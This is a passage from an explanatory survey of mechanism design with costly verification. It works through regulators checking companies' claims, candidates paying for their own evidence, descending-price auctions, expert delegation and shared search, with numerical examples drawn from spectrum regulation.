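Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that candidates can gain under this mechanism by becoming harder to check. If B could raise the cost of checking it from 0.02 to 0.09, for example by keeping poor records, it would replace A as the favoured company. B's chance of admission would rise from 48 to 58 per cent, and the regulator's expected payoff would fall from 0.635 to 0.606. A regulator that expects this may do better with a different rule.

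*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) finds that the idea of checking only the best claim extends from a single decision to candidates waiting in a queue. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) describes a natural generalisation with m favoured candidates, though its own model has a planner with several places to fill and a fixed number of free checks.

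### Weaker checks and weaker punishments

The planner has to commit to checking reports before it receives them. Otherwise, it would believe the reports once they arrived, so checking them would seem wasteful, and candidates who expected it to skip the check would lie. Ahmadzadeh's *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (2026) studies this problem with a single agent. A planner with full commitment inspects some types of agent at random, but with limited commitment, the planner's best equilibrium has no random inspection.

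Checks can also be inaccurate. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if the errors are small, a mechanism close to theirs is close to optimal. If a check reveals nothing, the planner can only admit the candidate with the highest average value. They don't resolve the cases in between. A fine for lying would allow the planner to check less often. If the fine hurts a liar as much as admission would benefit it, the planner needs to check only half the time in cases where it would otherwise always check.

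It may be too late to refuse a liar if the lie comes to light only after the company has been operating for a year. Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, assumes that a liar who is caught loses only a fraction c of the gain from admission. Even if every lie is caught, the liar keeps a share 1 − c, so honesty requires (1 − c)p(x) ≤ φ for every report x, where p(x) is the chance of admission after report x and φ is the chance after the worst report. If c is 0.8, no report can bring more than five times the worst report's chance of admission.

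This limit starts to matter when there are many candidates, because a candidate with a poor value then has little chance of being chosen if they report honestly. Li shows that the planner should then ignore differences between the very best claims, choosing at random among candidates whose claims are above an upper threshold and checking the one chosen. With enough candidates, the best mechanism is a shortlist of everyone whose claim is above a single threshold, plus some of the others. The planner picks one candidate from the shortlist at random and checks them only if their claim was above the threshold.

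### Candidates who are themselves unsure

A company may have only a rough idea of its own harm. Khalfan (2023), in *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection*, studies a single such candidate. Inspection then tells the planner something the candidate did not know and also discourages false claims. Khalfan and Vohra (2024), in *Sequential Information Acquisition and Optimal Search*, set out to extend the analysis to several candidates, where the planner must inspect a candidate before admitting it. This comes closest to adding private information to Weitzman's problem.

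In the model, a candidate is worth 1 if it is harmless and −1 if it is harmful. Only the candidate knows its probability p of being harmless. If the planner also knew p, it would inspect only candidates with p above the inspection cost k, starting with the highest p.

Inspection reveals whether a candidate is harmless, but not whether it reported p truthfully. A company with p = 0.1 can claim 0.9, and if it turns out to be harmless, nothing shows that the claim was false.

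Suppose a single company has p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, with equal probability, and inspection costs 0.3. A planner who knew p would inspect only when p = 0.9 and earn 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3 on average. But if reporting p = 0.1 means certain refusal, a company with p = 0.1 will report 0.9 to get a one-in-ten chance of admission. The planner could instead inspect the company whatever it reports, which earns 0.2 on average.

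The best mechanism rewards the bad type for reporting honestly. If the company reports a low p, the planner admits it with probability 0.1, whatever an inspection finds. The bad type then gains nothing by lying, and the planner earns 0.245. If the planner could admit companies without inspecting them, it would save the inspection fee on these admissions and earn 0.26.

This arrangement is uncomfortable for a regulator concerned with harm, because nine in ten of the companies it admits this way are harmful, and when inspection is required, it knows this when it admits them. If a harmful company were worth less than −2 instead of −1, the regulator would do better to inspect every company, and its decisions would not depend on the reports.

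Khalfan and Vohra obtain their results by writing Pandora's problem as a linear program, in which the planner maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. They treat each candidate as a job in a scheduling problem. Inspecting a candidate costs k and turns it into a job that pays a steady income in proportion to the candidate's value. The program's variables count how often the scheduler works on each job. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora proved in 1996 that an index rule solves programs of this type, and here the index is Weitzman's reservation value.

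For one candidate, with the discounting removed, the program is simple. Let I be the chance that the planner inspects, G the chance that it inspects, finds no harm and admits, and D the chance that it inspects, finds harm and admits anyway. The planner chooses them to

maximise G − D − kI, subject to I ≤ 1, G ≤ pI and D ≤ (1 − p)I.

The last two constraints prevent the planner from admitting more harmless or harmful candidates than its inspections turn up. When p is private, I, G and D all depend on the reported probability, and honesty adds one more constraint for every true p and false claim q:

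G(p) + D(p) ≥ (p/q) G(q) + ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) D(q).

The right-hand side is the liar's chance of admission. The planner acts as if the liar is harmless with probability q, but the true probability is p. The new constraint is also linear, so the problem is still a linear program.

With several candidates, the program uses each candidate's chances averaged over everything the others might report. A further theorem must then show that some actual sequence of inspections produces those averages. The solution for several candidates was still a conjecture in the 2024 paper, but Khalfan and Vohra (2025) state it as a theorem in slides with the same title.

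The solution has a single threshold, τ. The planner inspects candidates that claim a probability above τ in random order and admits one only if it is harmless. Candidates that claim a probability below τ get a small chance of admission whatever the inspection finds, just large enough to make a candidate with p = τ indifferent between the two groups. Because τ is below k, the planner inspects some candidates that it would ignore if it knew their true probabilities.

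The planner therefore loses most of the benefit of Weitzman's order. Suppose two candidates above the threshold have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each inspection costs 0.3. Inspecting the 0.9 candidate first earns 0.63 on average and inspecting the 0.6 candidate first earns 0.54, so a random order earns 0.585. The planner cannot do better by inspecting candidates with higher claims first, because then everyone would claim 0.9.

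The theorem describes the best mechanism among those that treat different reports differently, but a mechanism that ignores the reports can still be better, as the example with the severe harm showed. The model also allows only two values per candidate, and extending it to more would require a way to rank the candidates' private information from worse to better. Khalfan and Vohra say that requiring inspection "seems innocuous", since the solution for one candidate has the same form without that requirement. This is less convincing for several candidates, because the proof relies on an index rule that can fail when inspection is optional.

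### When the victim holds the information

Bobbio and colleagues model the radio-astronomy problem with an incumbent (the astronomers), one entrant (a company) and a regulator. Everyone knows v, the value to the astronomers of having the band to themselves. Only the astronomers know h, the harm they would suffer from interference, and only the company knows its benefit b. The astronomers cannot lose more than v, so the regulator should admit the company whenever b is greater than the smaller of h and v.

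Ordinarily, the company could compensate the astronomers, and the price would show what each side stood to gain or lose. Bobbio and colleagues rule this out for several reasons. Clean spectrum for science has no market price, and researchers might appear to be profiting from a resource that the government holds in trust. If the money went to a government agency instead, the agency might give science too little weight, and anti-corruption laws may forbid the payment. *Physics-grounded Mechanism Design for Spectrum Sharing between Passive and Active Users* (Yu, Brendle and colleagues, 2026) does allow payments, and lets a scientific instrument buy quiet periods from commercial users in an auction.

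The regulator can measure the interference at a cost k and charge the company a fee. It may neither subsidise the measurements nor keep a surplus, so the fees must equal the cost of the measurements on average. In the team's earlier paper, *Costly Measurements to Incentivize Spectrum Sharing* (Bobbio, Berry and colleagues, 2025), only the astronomers had private information and the regulator bore the cost of measurement.

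The astronomers want to keep the company out, so they are tempted to exaggerate. If a measurement exposes a lie, the regulator admits the company. But if the true harm is small, honesty would have had the same result, so a liar loses nothing by being caught. Any chance of escaping a check would therefore make lying worthwhile. For a given benefit b, the regulator has only three options:

- keep the company out whatever the astronomers claim, without measuring;
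- let it in whatever they claim, without measuring;
- let it in if the claimed harm is low, and otherwise measure for certain and keep it out only if the measurement confirms the claim.

The optimal mechanism uses all three, depending on two cutoffs for the company's benefit. The astronomers keep the band if the benefit is below the lower cutoff, and the company gets in if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, the regulator measures the harm if the claimed harm exceeds the company's benefit by more than v minus the upper cutoff.

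The company's fee is the lowest benefit it could have reported and still got in, given the astronomers' claim. Its report affects whether it gets in but not what it pays, so it has no reason to lie.

Suppose v is 6, a measurement costs 10, and the benefit and the interference are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Solving the program of Bobbio and colleagues for these numbers gives cutoffs of about 2.0 and 5.8, and so a margin of about 0.2.

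| Benefit b | Interference h | Decision | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Keep the company out without measuring | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | Let it in without measuring | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | Let it in without measuring | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | Measure, confirm the claim and keep it out | 0 |
| 5.9 | 9 | Let it in without measuring | 5.8 |

Only the decisions for a benefit of 4 with interference of 3 or 5 maximise the two sides' combined value. The other three lose some of it. In the first row, the regulator keeps out a harmless company, because a company with such a small benefit cannot pay enough to fund a measurement. In the third, it lets in a company that does slightly more harm than good, which saves a measurement. In the last, it lets in a company whose benefit is just below the 6 that the astronomers lose. The regulator makes no such mistakes when the benefit is above 6, because the astronomers cannot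 lose more than the band is worth to them.

The table also shows that the regulator measures only when it is about to keep the company out, and a company that stays out pays nothing. Fees from companies that get in without a measurement must therefore cover measurements made on other occasions. Bobbio and colleagues balance the budget only on average and leave open how to balance it in each case. Raising the lower cutoff raises the minimum fee and reduces the number of measurements, so the regulator can afford to measure over a wider range of benefits. A computer can quickly find the two cutoffs that settle this trade-off.

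A higher measurement cost brings the cutoffs closer together until the regulator stops measuring. A more valuable band raises both cutoffs, so the company gets access less often. In a second version of the model, interference grows in proportion to the company's activity, so h is a multiple of b, and only the astronomers know the multiple. Between the cutoffs, the regulator then measures if the claimed multiple is above a fixed level, whatever the company's benefit.

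The regulator's objective leaves out the cost of measurements, on the ground that fees cover it. In the example, the mechanism raises the combined value of the band by 1.06 on average compared with always letting the company in, which is over 98 per cent of what a fully informed regulator could achieve. But the regulator measures 22 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 2.2. If that spending counts as a loss to society, it would be better to always let the company in free of charge. The main results apply only when measurements are expensive, and the paper's own illustrations use costs of 20 to 50 for a band worth 2 to 6.

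Cheap measurements cause a different problem. The regulator is not allowed to keep a surplus, so if measuring were free, it could not charge a fee and would have no way to make the company reveal its benefit.

### Several entrants with different harms

When several companies would cause different harms, the astronomers have to report a harm for each company, and they can lie about one company to steer the regulator towards another.

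Suppose the regulator can admit only one company. Company A would bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, and company B a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1. The regulator should admit A, for a net value of 8 instead of 4, but the astronomers prefer B. If they claim that A's harm is 9, A appears to be worth only 1, and the regulator chooses B. Checking the winner, as in the favoured-candidate mechanism, would not expose the false claim, because the astronomers reported B's harm truthfully. The regulator has to check the claim about A, the company it is about to refuse.

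With n companies, up to n − 1 refusals may depend on claims of this kind, so one check may no longer be enough. Random checks do not solve the problem if the only penalty for lying about A is that the regulator admits A, because an honest report would have had the same result. The regulator could threaten to admit the most harmful company instead, but it would have to be willing to carry out the threat, which would hurt everyone.

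Lies can also change the order of inspection. Suppose the astronomers know only the probability that each company's harm is mild, and the regulator must inspect a company, at a cost of 1, before admitting it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 16 | 8 |
| Mild harm | 6 | 1 |
| Severe harm | 20 | 20 |
| True probability of mild harm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reservation value | 8.75 | 5.75 |

If the astronomers are honest, the regulator inspects A first and admits it if its harm is mild. The astronomers lose 4.96 on average, and the regulator's expected payoff is 7.92. If they claim that A's probability of mild harm is only 0.2, A's reservation value falls to 5 and the regulator starts with B. This reduces the astronomers' average loss to 1.76 and the regulator's expected payoff to 6. B's harm is mild four times out of five, and in those cases the regulator never inspects A. When the regulator does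 inspect A, neither result proves that the astronomers lied about the probability.

The companies' own reports are less of a problem. A fee can keep a company honest only if reporting a higher benefit never reduces the company's chance of being admitted. Weitzman's rule meets this condition because an extra unit of benefit raises both a company's net value and its reservation value by one unit.

The budget is harder to balance than with one entrant, because the number of inspections depends on their results. With honest reports in the example, the regulator makes 1.2 inspections on average. But 4 per cent of the time it inspects both companies, finds severe harm in each, and has no entrant to charge. When a company does enter, the regulator cannot just add the cost of earlier inspections to its fee, because the fee that keeps a company honest depends on its rivals and on the harms, not on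 how many inspections came before.

This problem appears to have no published solution as of December 2026. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) designs a mechanism for ordering inspections when several players hold private beliefs about what the inspections will find, but its inspections require only time.

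## What if the candidates have to pay for the evidence themselves?

A regulator can leave the measuring to the companies and demand proof that their interference is mild. This saves the regulator the inspection fees, but a company will pay for a measurement only if it has a good enough chance of admission. Every extra applicant reduces that chance, so the regulator needs a procedure that finds a good candidate and keeps the candidates willing to supply evidence.

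In *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023) find the best procedure for a planner with one place to fill. As in their work on favoured candidates, every candidate wants the place and no money changes hands, but here the candidates initially know no more than the planner. A candidate can pay k, measured as a fraction of what admission is worth to it, to learn its own net value x and obtain proof of it. A candidate with k = 0.4 therefore pays for evidence only if its chance of admission is at least 0.4. In one example, a university's departments compete for a post, and each must work out what it would do with the post.

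In this model, the planner never gains by admitting a candidate without verification. Evidence costs the planner nothing, so it can ask the candidate for proof and promise admission unless the result is very poor.

### Why the planner hides the queue

Suppose two candidates each have a net value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the planner asks both for evidence and admits the better one, each has an even chance of being admitted, so neither will pay more than 0.5 to provide it.

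The planner can do better by asking the candidates one at a time. It picks the first candidate at random and admits that candidate at once if its value is above a threshold, say 0.5. Otherwise it asks the other candidate and admits the better of the two. A candidate's chance of admission then depends on whether it is asked first or second.

- A candidate that knows it is first wins half the time by beating the threshold. It also wins if both values are below 0.5 and its own is higher, which adds 0.125. Its total chance is 0.625.
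- A candidate that knows it is second also knows that its rival fell short. It wins if its value is above 0.5, and half the time if it isn't, so its chance is 0.75.
- A candidate that does not know its place has an overall chance of 1/2, by symmetry. The planner asks it for evidence three times out of four, so its chance once asked is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3.

With this threshold, both candidates will pay for evidence that costs up to 0.625 if they know their places in the queue, and up to 2/3 if they do not. The second candidate has more incentive to pay than it needs, and hiding the queue shifts some of that excess to the first.

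If evidence costs 2/3 and the candidates know their places in the order, the planner has to offer the first candidate better terms. The planner can either lower the threshold to 0.42 or keep it at 0.5 and give the first candidate a head start of 1/12 when comparing the two values.

| Plan when evidence costs 2/3 | Threshold | Expected value of the candidate admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit either candidate without evidence | none | 0.500 |
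| Places known, no head start | 0.42 | 0.635 |
| Places known, head start of 1/12 for the first | 0.50 | 0.644 |
| Places hidden | 0.50 | 0.646 |
| Evidence free, both candidates supply it | none | 0.667 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues concede that secrecy may be hard to keep, because candidates who know when the process began can estimate how many others came before them. In this example, the planner loses very little by being open if it compensates the first candidate with a head start.

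### More candidates, lower standards

With n identical candidates, the planner can ask everyone and admit the best as long as k is at most 1/n. When k is higher, it asks the candidates in random order and sets the threshold so that

1/k = 1 + F + F² + … + Fⁿ⁻¹,

where F is the probability that a candidate's value falls below the threshold. The right-hand side is the average number of candidates that the planner asks. That average is therefore 1/k, however many candidates apply.

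| Number of candidates, with k = 2/3 | Threshold | Average number asked | Expected value of the candidate admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.5 | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 1.5 | 0.663 |
| Very many | 0.333 | 1.5 | 0.667 |

When there are more candidates, the planner accepts lower values, because otherwise each candidate would have too small a chance of being chosen to justify paying for the evidence. The planner still gains from the extra candidates because, although it stops after one candidate more often, it can also search for longer when the early results are poor. It therefore never benefits from excluding some of a group of identical candidates, though it can benefit from excluding some when candidates differ.

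### Candidates who are hard to motivate

When costs or distributions differ, each candidate has its own condition for taking part. As before, A equals 1 if the planner admits the candidate, and I equals 1 if the candidate supplies evidence. The candidate is willing to take part if E[A] ≥ kE[I].

The planner maximises the expected value of whomever it admits, subject to one such condition per candidate. It can handle these conditions in the same way as parity rules and quotas, by putting a price λ on each. The price is the rate at which the planner's payoff would rise if the condition were slightly weaker. Adding λ(E[A] − kE[I]) for each candidate turns the planner's objective into

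E[ sum over candidates of ( A(x + λ) − Iλk ) ].

Once the values of λ are fixed, this is Weitzman's problem. Candidate i's box contains x + λ instead of x, and opening it costs λk. The planner pays nothing for the evidence, but the candidate's cost comes back into its calculation through λ. The reservation value z solves

λk = E[max(x + λ − z, 0)],

and the planner follows Weitzman's rule with these numbers. It then sets each λ so that the candidate is just willing to pay. If a candidate would pay anyway, its λ is 0, and the planner asks it for certain. The method finds the true optimum because the planner may randomise between procedures, which rules out the gaps that can otherwise separate a priced problem from the original.

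The constant λ works like extra points on a candidate's score, and a candidate that is harder to motivate gets more points. Suppose company A's evidence costs 0.5 and company B's costs 0.8, with values again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of evidence k | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Added constant λ | 0.031 | 0.156 |
| Reservation value z | 0.854 | 0.656 |
| Chance that the planner asks for evidence | 1 | 0.625 |
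| Chance of admission | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The planner asks A first and admits it if x + 0.031 exceeds B's reservation value of 0.656, that is, if x is above 0.625. Otherwise it asks B and admits B unless A's value is more than 0.125 higher than B's. Once asked, B has a 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 chance of admission, which is just enough to cover its cost. The expected value of the admitted company is 0.654, compared with 0.5 without B.

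Because of the extra points, the planner sometimes admits B when A has proved more valuable. The planner has to announce this policy in advance and stick to it, since B would not pay for evidence if it expected the planner to pick the more valuable candidate.

### Tiers

Candidates with the same reservation value form a tier. The planner starts with the highest tier and asks its members in random order, stopping as soon as someone's x + λ exceeds the tier's reservation value. If no one's does, the planner lowers its standard to the next tier's reservation value. It admits the best candidate so far if that candidate now qualifies, and otherwise starts asking the next tier. In the example above, A and B are each alone in a tier.

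Tiers help when one candidate's evidence is much more expensive than everyone else's. With a single threshold, the planner would have to set a low standard for everyone to give that candidate a reasonable chance, and would then often settle for a mediocre candidate from the rest. With tiers, the planner lowers the standard only after all the others have failed to meet a higher one.

Placing a weak candidate later protects it from competition, because it can infer from a request for evidence that the earlier candidates did poorly. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that if one candidate has costs no higher than another's and a distribution of values at least as good throughout, the planner is at least as likely to ask that candidate for evidence as the other. If the two are in different tiers, the stronger candidate is in the higher tier.

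The planner chooses λ as part of the solution here, and similar candidates end up with identical reservation values, so they share a tier. In Weitzman's problem, such ties happen only by accident. For two candidates with evenly spread values, solving the conditions shows that if B's evidence costs 0.62, they share a tier whenever A's evidence costs between about 0.55 and 0.68. Outside that range, the candidate with the cheaper evidence always goes first.

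### What Border's theorem contributes

Weitzman's rule lets the planner break ties in any way, because every way has the same payoff. But when candidates pay for the evidence, the way the planner breaks ties determines who will take part, so it needs to know which combinations of chances it can offer the tied candidates.

For the two identical candidates with a threshold of 0.5, let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities that the planner asks each of them. A candidate with a value above 0.5 wins whenever the planner asks it, so the probability that such a candidate wins is 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. At least one such candidate exists with probability 0.75, and in that case one of them must win, so e₁ + e₂ = 1.5. The planner can ask each candidate with probability 0.75, or ask one for certain and the other with probability 0.5, but it cannot promise to ask both for certain.

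Border's 1991 theorem gives conditions of this kind for allocating a single object. They require that the members of any group win no more often than the group contains someone who qualifies. Ben-Porath and colleagues adapt these conditions to evidence and use the theorem to show that the adapted conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. The planner can achieve any chances that satisfy them by drawing a complete order from a lottery before the search begins.

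Weitzman's rule leaves open the order of inspection within a tier, and the planner can settle it with a lottery drawn in advance. Letting the order depend on earlier results would vastly increase the number of possible procedures, but a lottery can give every candidate the same chances and the planner the same expected payoff.

### Admitting harmful candidates to obtain evidence

So far every candidate has been worth admitting. When some do more harm than good, the planner may have to knowingly admit a few of them.

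Suppose two companies each bring a benefit of 0.6 and a harm equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Evidence costs each company 2/3 of what admission is worth to it. If the regulator promises to admit only companies whose benefit exceeds their harm, a company's chance of admission is at most 0.6, which is less than 2/3, so neither company will pay for evidence. The regulator can then admit a company only without evidence, which gives an average payoff of 0.1.

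The method of Ben-Porath and colleagues raises the average payoff to about 0.25. The regulator admits the first company immediately if its harm is below 0.55. Otherwise it asks the second company for evidence and admits the less harmful of the two, unless both harms exceed 0.82. It therefore sometimes admits a company that has just proved its harm is 0.8, even though the benefit is only 0.6. If the regulator cannot commit to such a decision, or the law forbids it, the regulator gets no evidence in this example.

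The effect can be stronger if a company gains most from admission when it does the most harm, for instance because a more powerful signal serves more customers. Then λ multiplies the company's gain, and the optimal procedure may admit the company more often at some high levels of harm than at lower ones.

These results assume that the planner doesn't care how much the candidates spend. If the planner does care, the same method works as long as a candidate would have to pay for the information anyway before using the place. The results also assume that candidates have no private information before they buy evidence. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies a single agent that already has such information when it starts looking for evidence.

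### Charging for a place in the search

Without money, the planner can motivate candidates only through their chances of admission, which distorts its choice. Payments can remove this distortion. *Auctions with costly information acquisition* (Crémer, Spiegel and Zheng, 2009) studies a seller with one object and several buyers, who must each pay to learn what it is worth to them. The paper proves that the seller can follow the best search procedure exactly and keep the entire surplus.

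The seller charges each buyer an admission fee equal to the buyer's expected profit from taking part, which is possible because buyers have no private information when they agree to the fee. The seller then asks buyers to inspect in Weitzman's order. After each inspection, it holds an auction among the buyers who have inspected, with a separate reserve price for each buyer. It sets these prices so that a buyer bids only if their value is at least as high as the next buyer's reservation value, the condition under which the search should stop.

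Suppose two buyers' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and inspection costs 0.08. Each buyer's reservation value is then 0.6. Each pays an admission fee of 0.108. The first buyer inspects the object and can then buy it for 0.42. A first buyer who values the object at exactly 0.6 is indifferent between accepting this price and waiting for an auction against the second buyer, so the first buyer accepts only if their value is at least 0.6. If the first buyer refuses, the second inspects and they compete in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid. The seller's average revenue is 0.528, which is the whole surplus from the best possible search.

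The general theorem also covers correlated values and simultaneous inspections, because the seller can use payments that make each buyer bear the effect of their report on everyone else. Finding the best search procedure may still be very hard, but the buyers' incentives cause no further loss.

This result requires the seller to know each buyer's inspection cost and distribution of values, and to be able to keep buyers from seeing the information until their turn. Crémer and colleagues also assume that a buyer has to inspect the object before using it anyway, as a builder has to study the plans before starting work.

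### A falling price

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a much simpler auction, the descending-price (Dutch) auction, can coordinate inspections even when bidders have private information about their costs and prospects. The price starts high and falls until somebody claims the object, and bidders decide for themselves when to inspect.

A bidder waits to inspect until the price is low enough to make inspection worthwhile, and can then be sure of buying at the current price. If the inspection reveals a value above the bidder's reservation value, the bidder claims the object immediately. Otherwise the bidder waits for a lower price. This avoids the waste described in the capped-value proof, because no bidder pays for an inspection, finds a value above their reservation value and then loses the object.

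A rising-price auction doesn't give bidders this assurance. With only two bidders, each either inspects at the start or bids without inspecting. The example with an inspection cost of 0.08 shows the resulting loss.

| Procedure | Total surplus | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both buyers inspect at the start | 0.507 | depends on the fees |
| One inspects at the start, the other bids uninformed | 0.508 | depends on the fees |
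| Falling price, no admission fees | 0.528 | 0.312 |
| Weitzman's order with admission fees | 0.528 | 0.528 |

Under the falling price, each bidder inspects at a random moment while the price is between 0.42 and 0.30. A bidder who finds a value below 0.6 waits until the price reaches half that value, and by then the other bidder has inspected too. The search therefore follows Weitzman's rule without anyone organising it. Each bidder keeps an average profit of 0.108, which an admission fee would have taken.

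Full efficiency requires bidders who are alike at the outset, have independent private information and play a symmetric equilibrium. If they differ or their information is correlated, any equilibrium still achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible surplus. Both results assume that a bidder must inspect the object before taking it. If inspection is optional, the guarantee drops to about 32 per cent, because a bidder deciding whether to skip it needs to know that the price will not fall much further and cannot learn this by watching the price fall.

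The losses may be far smaller in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the sale of a start-up to five bidders, with inspection costs averaging a third of the company's value. The falling-price auction lost about 0.01 per cent of the best possible surplus, compared with 3 per cent for a second-price auction in which everyone decided at once whether to inspect. The second-price auction lost half the surplus when they used 20 bidders and chose parameters to make it look as bad as possible. In a second simulation, based on estimates from US timber auctions, the falling-price auction lost 0.02 per cent and the second-price auction 2.5 per cent. The start-up figures rest on press reports and guesses about how much bidders know beforehand, but the falling-price auction still lost less in almost all the variations. The losses were similar only when there were two bidders.

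Both kinds of auction are designed to find the bidder who values the object most. A regulator also cares about harm to others, so it would have to add a charge for each company's harm, which would require measuring that harm. Ben-Porath and colleagues rule out payments partly for a similar reason, since the candidate willing to pay most may be one of the least valuable to the planner.

### Asking an expert

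The planner might instead consult someone who already knows all the net values, such as an engineer who has worked with every company's equipment. But the expert may have favourites, unknown to the planner, and may lie about a candidate's value. Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, study a planner who can inspect candidates, approve one without inspecting it, ask such an expert to propose one, or combine these options.

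Inspecting without the expert can be very wasteful. Suppose there are 100 companies, each worth 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise worth 0, and each inspection costs 0.99. A planner on its own can earn no more than 1 on average, because finding a good company costs nearly as much as the company is worth. With an expert, the planner can announce that it will inspect one company the expert proposes and admit it only if it is worth 100. The expert then gains nothing by proposing a bad company. At least one good company exists 63 per cent of the time, so the planner earns about 62.8 on average with at most one inspection.

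Relying on the expert alone can also fail. If the planner accepts proposals without inspecting them, the expert will name a favourite. If the planner inspects every proposal, the fee may exceed any possible gain. Suppose the only company is certain to be worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The planner earns nothing if it inspects the expert's proposal, but earns 1 if it approves the company without inspection.

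When consulting the expert is free, Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that choosing between two plans guarantees at least a third of the best achievable payoff. One plan is to approve the candidate with the highest average value without inspecting it. The other is to inspect only the candidate the expert proposes and approve it if x − k reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

To see where the third comes from, let U be the highest average net value, and let M be the average of the largest x − k, where a negative value counts as 0. Whatever the planner does, an expert could have preferences that limit the planner to at most U + M. Approving the candidate with the highest average net value without verification earns U, and a well-chosen threshold earns at least M/2, so the better of the two earns at least a third of U + M. If all inspections cost the same, the guarantee rises to a half.

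The planner may have to pay a fee to consult the expert. If the fee is a quarter of M, the guarantee falls to a quarter of the optimum. When the fee is high enough, the planner can ignore the expert and still guarantee roughly half the optimum. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave open what the planner can guarantee at moderately high fees, and whether it could do better by randomising. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, because the problem includes optional inspection as a special case.

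### Sharing the work

Two agencies may also share a search that benefits both, as when neighbouring countries look for one satellite operator to serve them. Each would like the other to pay for the inspections. *Collaborative Search for a Public Good* (Titova, 2021) models two searchers who both receive the full value of the best candidate they find. In each period, one of them is picked at random and can pay to inspect a candidate, do nothing or propose to stop. The search stops early only if the other agrees.

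In the symmetric equilibrium, the team inspects candidates in Weitzman's order and stops when a single searcher would. Both members want the same final result, so neither gains by inspecting the wrong candidate or stopping too soon. They disagree only about who should pay, and if inspection is expensive enough, the member whose turn it is sometimes does nothing, hoping the other will act later.

Suppose one company has a net value of 10 with probability 0.8 and is otherwise too harmful to admit. An inspection costs 1.6 and takes one period, and a payoff loses 5 per cent of its value for each period it is delayed. A single agency would inspect at once and earn 0.95 × 8 − 1.6 = 6 on average. In a team, each agency has only a 39 per cent chance of inspecting when its turn comes, so the inspection starts about one and a half periods late on average. There is no delay if the inspection costs 0.72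 or less.

Each agency still prefers the team, where it expects to earn 6.3, more than it would alone, because it pays for the inspection only half the time. If the agencies could agree to inspect immediately and choose the payer at random, each would earn 6.8. A manager of both agencies who cared only about getting a good result quickly would therefore give the whole search to one of them.

A better fallback shortens the wait. If the agencies already have a candidate worth 5, the chance of inspection in each period rises from 39 to 46 per cent. Neither agency can collect that fallback without the other's consent while the company is still worth inspecting, so it mainly makes finishing the search more attractive. With several candidates, the best find improves as the search goes on, but the remaining candidates become less promising. Titova finds that the delays can therefore grow or shrink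 from one inspection to the next.
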